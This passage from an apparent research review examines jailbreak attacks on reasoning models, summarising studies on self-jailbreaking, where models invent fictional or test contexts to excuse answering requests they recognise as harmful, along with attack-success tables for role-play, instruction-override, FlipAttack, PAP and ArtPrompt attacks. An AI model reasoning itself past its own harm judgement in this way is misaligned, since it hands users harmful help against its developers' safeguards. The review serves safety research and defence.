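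In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) gave plain requests (depth zero) to models that developers had trained further on harmless mathematics or programming problems to improve their reasoning. Attack success on the StrongREJECT requests was below 5% before that training and between 60% and 95% afterwards. Yong and Bach set a low threshold for counting an answer as harmful, so many of the harmful answers may have given only limited help.

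Between 20% and 60% of the successes involved self-jailbreaking. In its reasoning trace, the model often introduced a context that the user had not mentioned, such as a security test, a hypothetical question or a piece of fiction. Fictional frames and tests that the model introduces itself do not count towards requested depth.

In over 85% of these self-jailbreaks, the model had correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in its trace. When Yong and Bach asked the models to classify the same requests, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. This supports the second premise for plain requests and counts against the third.

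Yong and Bach's results also suggest that recognition can fade while the model reasons. In one model, s1.1-7B, they measured the internal activity associated with perceived harmfulness, which weakened after sentences that supplied an innocent explanation. Artificially strengthening this activity brought back refusals. The wrapped prompts in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* produced a similar weakening between the request and the start of the answer, without any written reasoning.

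The two studies report very different shares for self-jailbreaking, partly because they define it differently. Mao and colleagues include answers where the model's reasoning treated a warning as enough, and these made up their largest category. They also used jailbreak prompts, while Yong and Bach used plain requests, and the two studies tested mostly different models.

Training can strengthen the link between recognition and refusal. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training of s1.1-7B, and the model then refused over 95% of harmful requests. Mao and colleagues retrained Qwen3-32B on corrected reasoning traces, which cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 35.2% to 3.2% with almost no loss on mathematics. Qin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to refuse while staying in character. On new cases, attack success fell from 25.8% to 8.6%, and the model stayed in character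 about as well as before. None of the three teams tested whether the improvement holds when one story contains another.

### Does having more time to reason help?

Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, used 35 automated attack probes to compare three reasoning models with three similar non-reasoning models. The average attack success rate was 42.51% for the reasoning models and 45.53% for the others. The reasoning models' small advantage depends on the mix of attacks, as the results by category show.

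| Attack category | Probes | With reasoning (%) | Without reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 17 | 41.5 | 37.6 |
| Instructions that override earlier ones | 6 | 58.2 | 67.4 |
| Malicious software | 4 | 65.5 | 84.4 |
| Harmful web code | 4 | 4.4 | 33.1 |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 53.2 | 49.4 |
| Automated multi-step search | 1 | 63.0 | 30.8 |
| Added suffix | 1 | 29.9 | 7.7 |

Weighting the seven categories equally reverses the result, to 45.1% with reasoning and 44.4% without. On role-play, the category closest to fiction, the reasoning models did slightly worse. The role-play probes give the model a role that supposedly has no rules. This is a single frame, and it may contain little story.

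The pairs are also imperfectly matched. One compares Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama with a 49-billion-parameter version that Nvidia retrained, so size and safety training may differ as well as reasoning. In a separate experiment on AdvBench, Wu and colleagues ran a cleaner test by switching reasoning on and off in the same model, using Qwen3-8B and GLM-4.6. The table gives refusal rates for plain requests and for three attacks that disguise the wording or use persuasion, none of which uses nested fiction.

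| Request | Qwen3-8B, off (%) | Qwen3-8B, on (%) | GLM-4.6, off (%) | GLM-4.6, on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| FlipAttack | 92.3 | 57.4 | 95.2 | 70.6 |
| PAP | 85.6 | 73.1 | 90.4 | 84.0 |
| ArtPrompt | 46.4 | 40.0 | 58.1 | 39.6 |

Reasoning barely changed the refusal rate for plain requests but lowered it under every attack, so a test using only plain requests would have missed the effect. The figures don't show how many of the extra answers were harmful, and Lu and colleagues' results suggest that a reasoning model can respond nearly as often while giving less harmful answers.

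Wu and colleagues propose that a long reasoning trace competes with the prompt for attention, because attention weights always add to 1. If every token had equal weight, a 100-token prompt followed by 4,000 tokens of reasoning would receive about 2% of the total. Long harmless reasoning can also weaken refusal, as this explanation would predict.

To test whether distance from the prompt weakens refusals, the researchers repeated the original prompt after the reasoning, just before the final answer. Qwen3-8B's average refusal rate under the three attacks was 74.7% with reasoning off and 56.8% with it on. Repeating the prompt raised it to 61.8%, recovering about 5 of the 18 points lost. A fixed safety reminder in the same place recovered about 7. Distance from the prompt may explain part of the loss, but most of it seems to have another cause.

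### Reasoning length is not nesting depth

Reasoning length is how much the model writes before answering, and nesting depth is the number of fictional layers in the prompt. A model can reason for pages about a plain request or respond to a five-layer story without reasoning. But length and depth may rise together, because a complicated story gives the model more to work through. If a reasoning model refused less often as depth increased, the cause could be the added layers or the longer reasoning.

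None of the studies here varied both. A minimal experiment would take a model whose reasoning can be switched off and test plain and three-layer requests in each mode. If R is the refusal rate, the effect of reasoning on the loss from nesting is

[R(3, on) − R(0, on)] − [R(3, off) − R(0, off)].

Suppose nesting lowers the refusal rate from 95% to 70% with reasoning on, and from 95% to 50% with it off. The difference between the two changes is −25 − (−45) = 20, so reasoning has prevented 20 points of the loss. A negative difference would mean that reasoning made nesting more damaging.

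By testing more depths, researchers could also use the traces to find which step fails. At each depth, they could record whether the model identifies the request in its trace, whether it notes the harm there, and whether its final answer is a refusal. If identification fails first, the model is losing track of the layers, and a more capable model may do better. If the model still notes the harm at depth four but refuses less often than at depth one, the problem lies in what it does after understanding the request, and better comprehension will not help.
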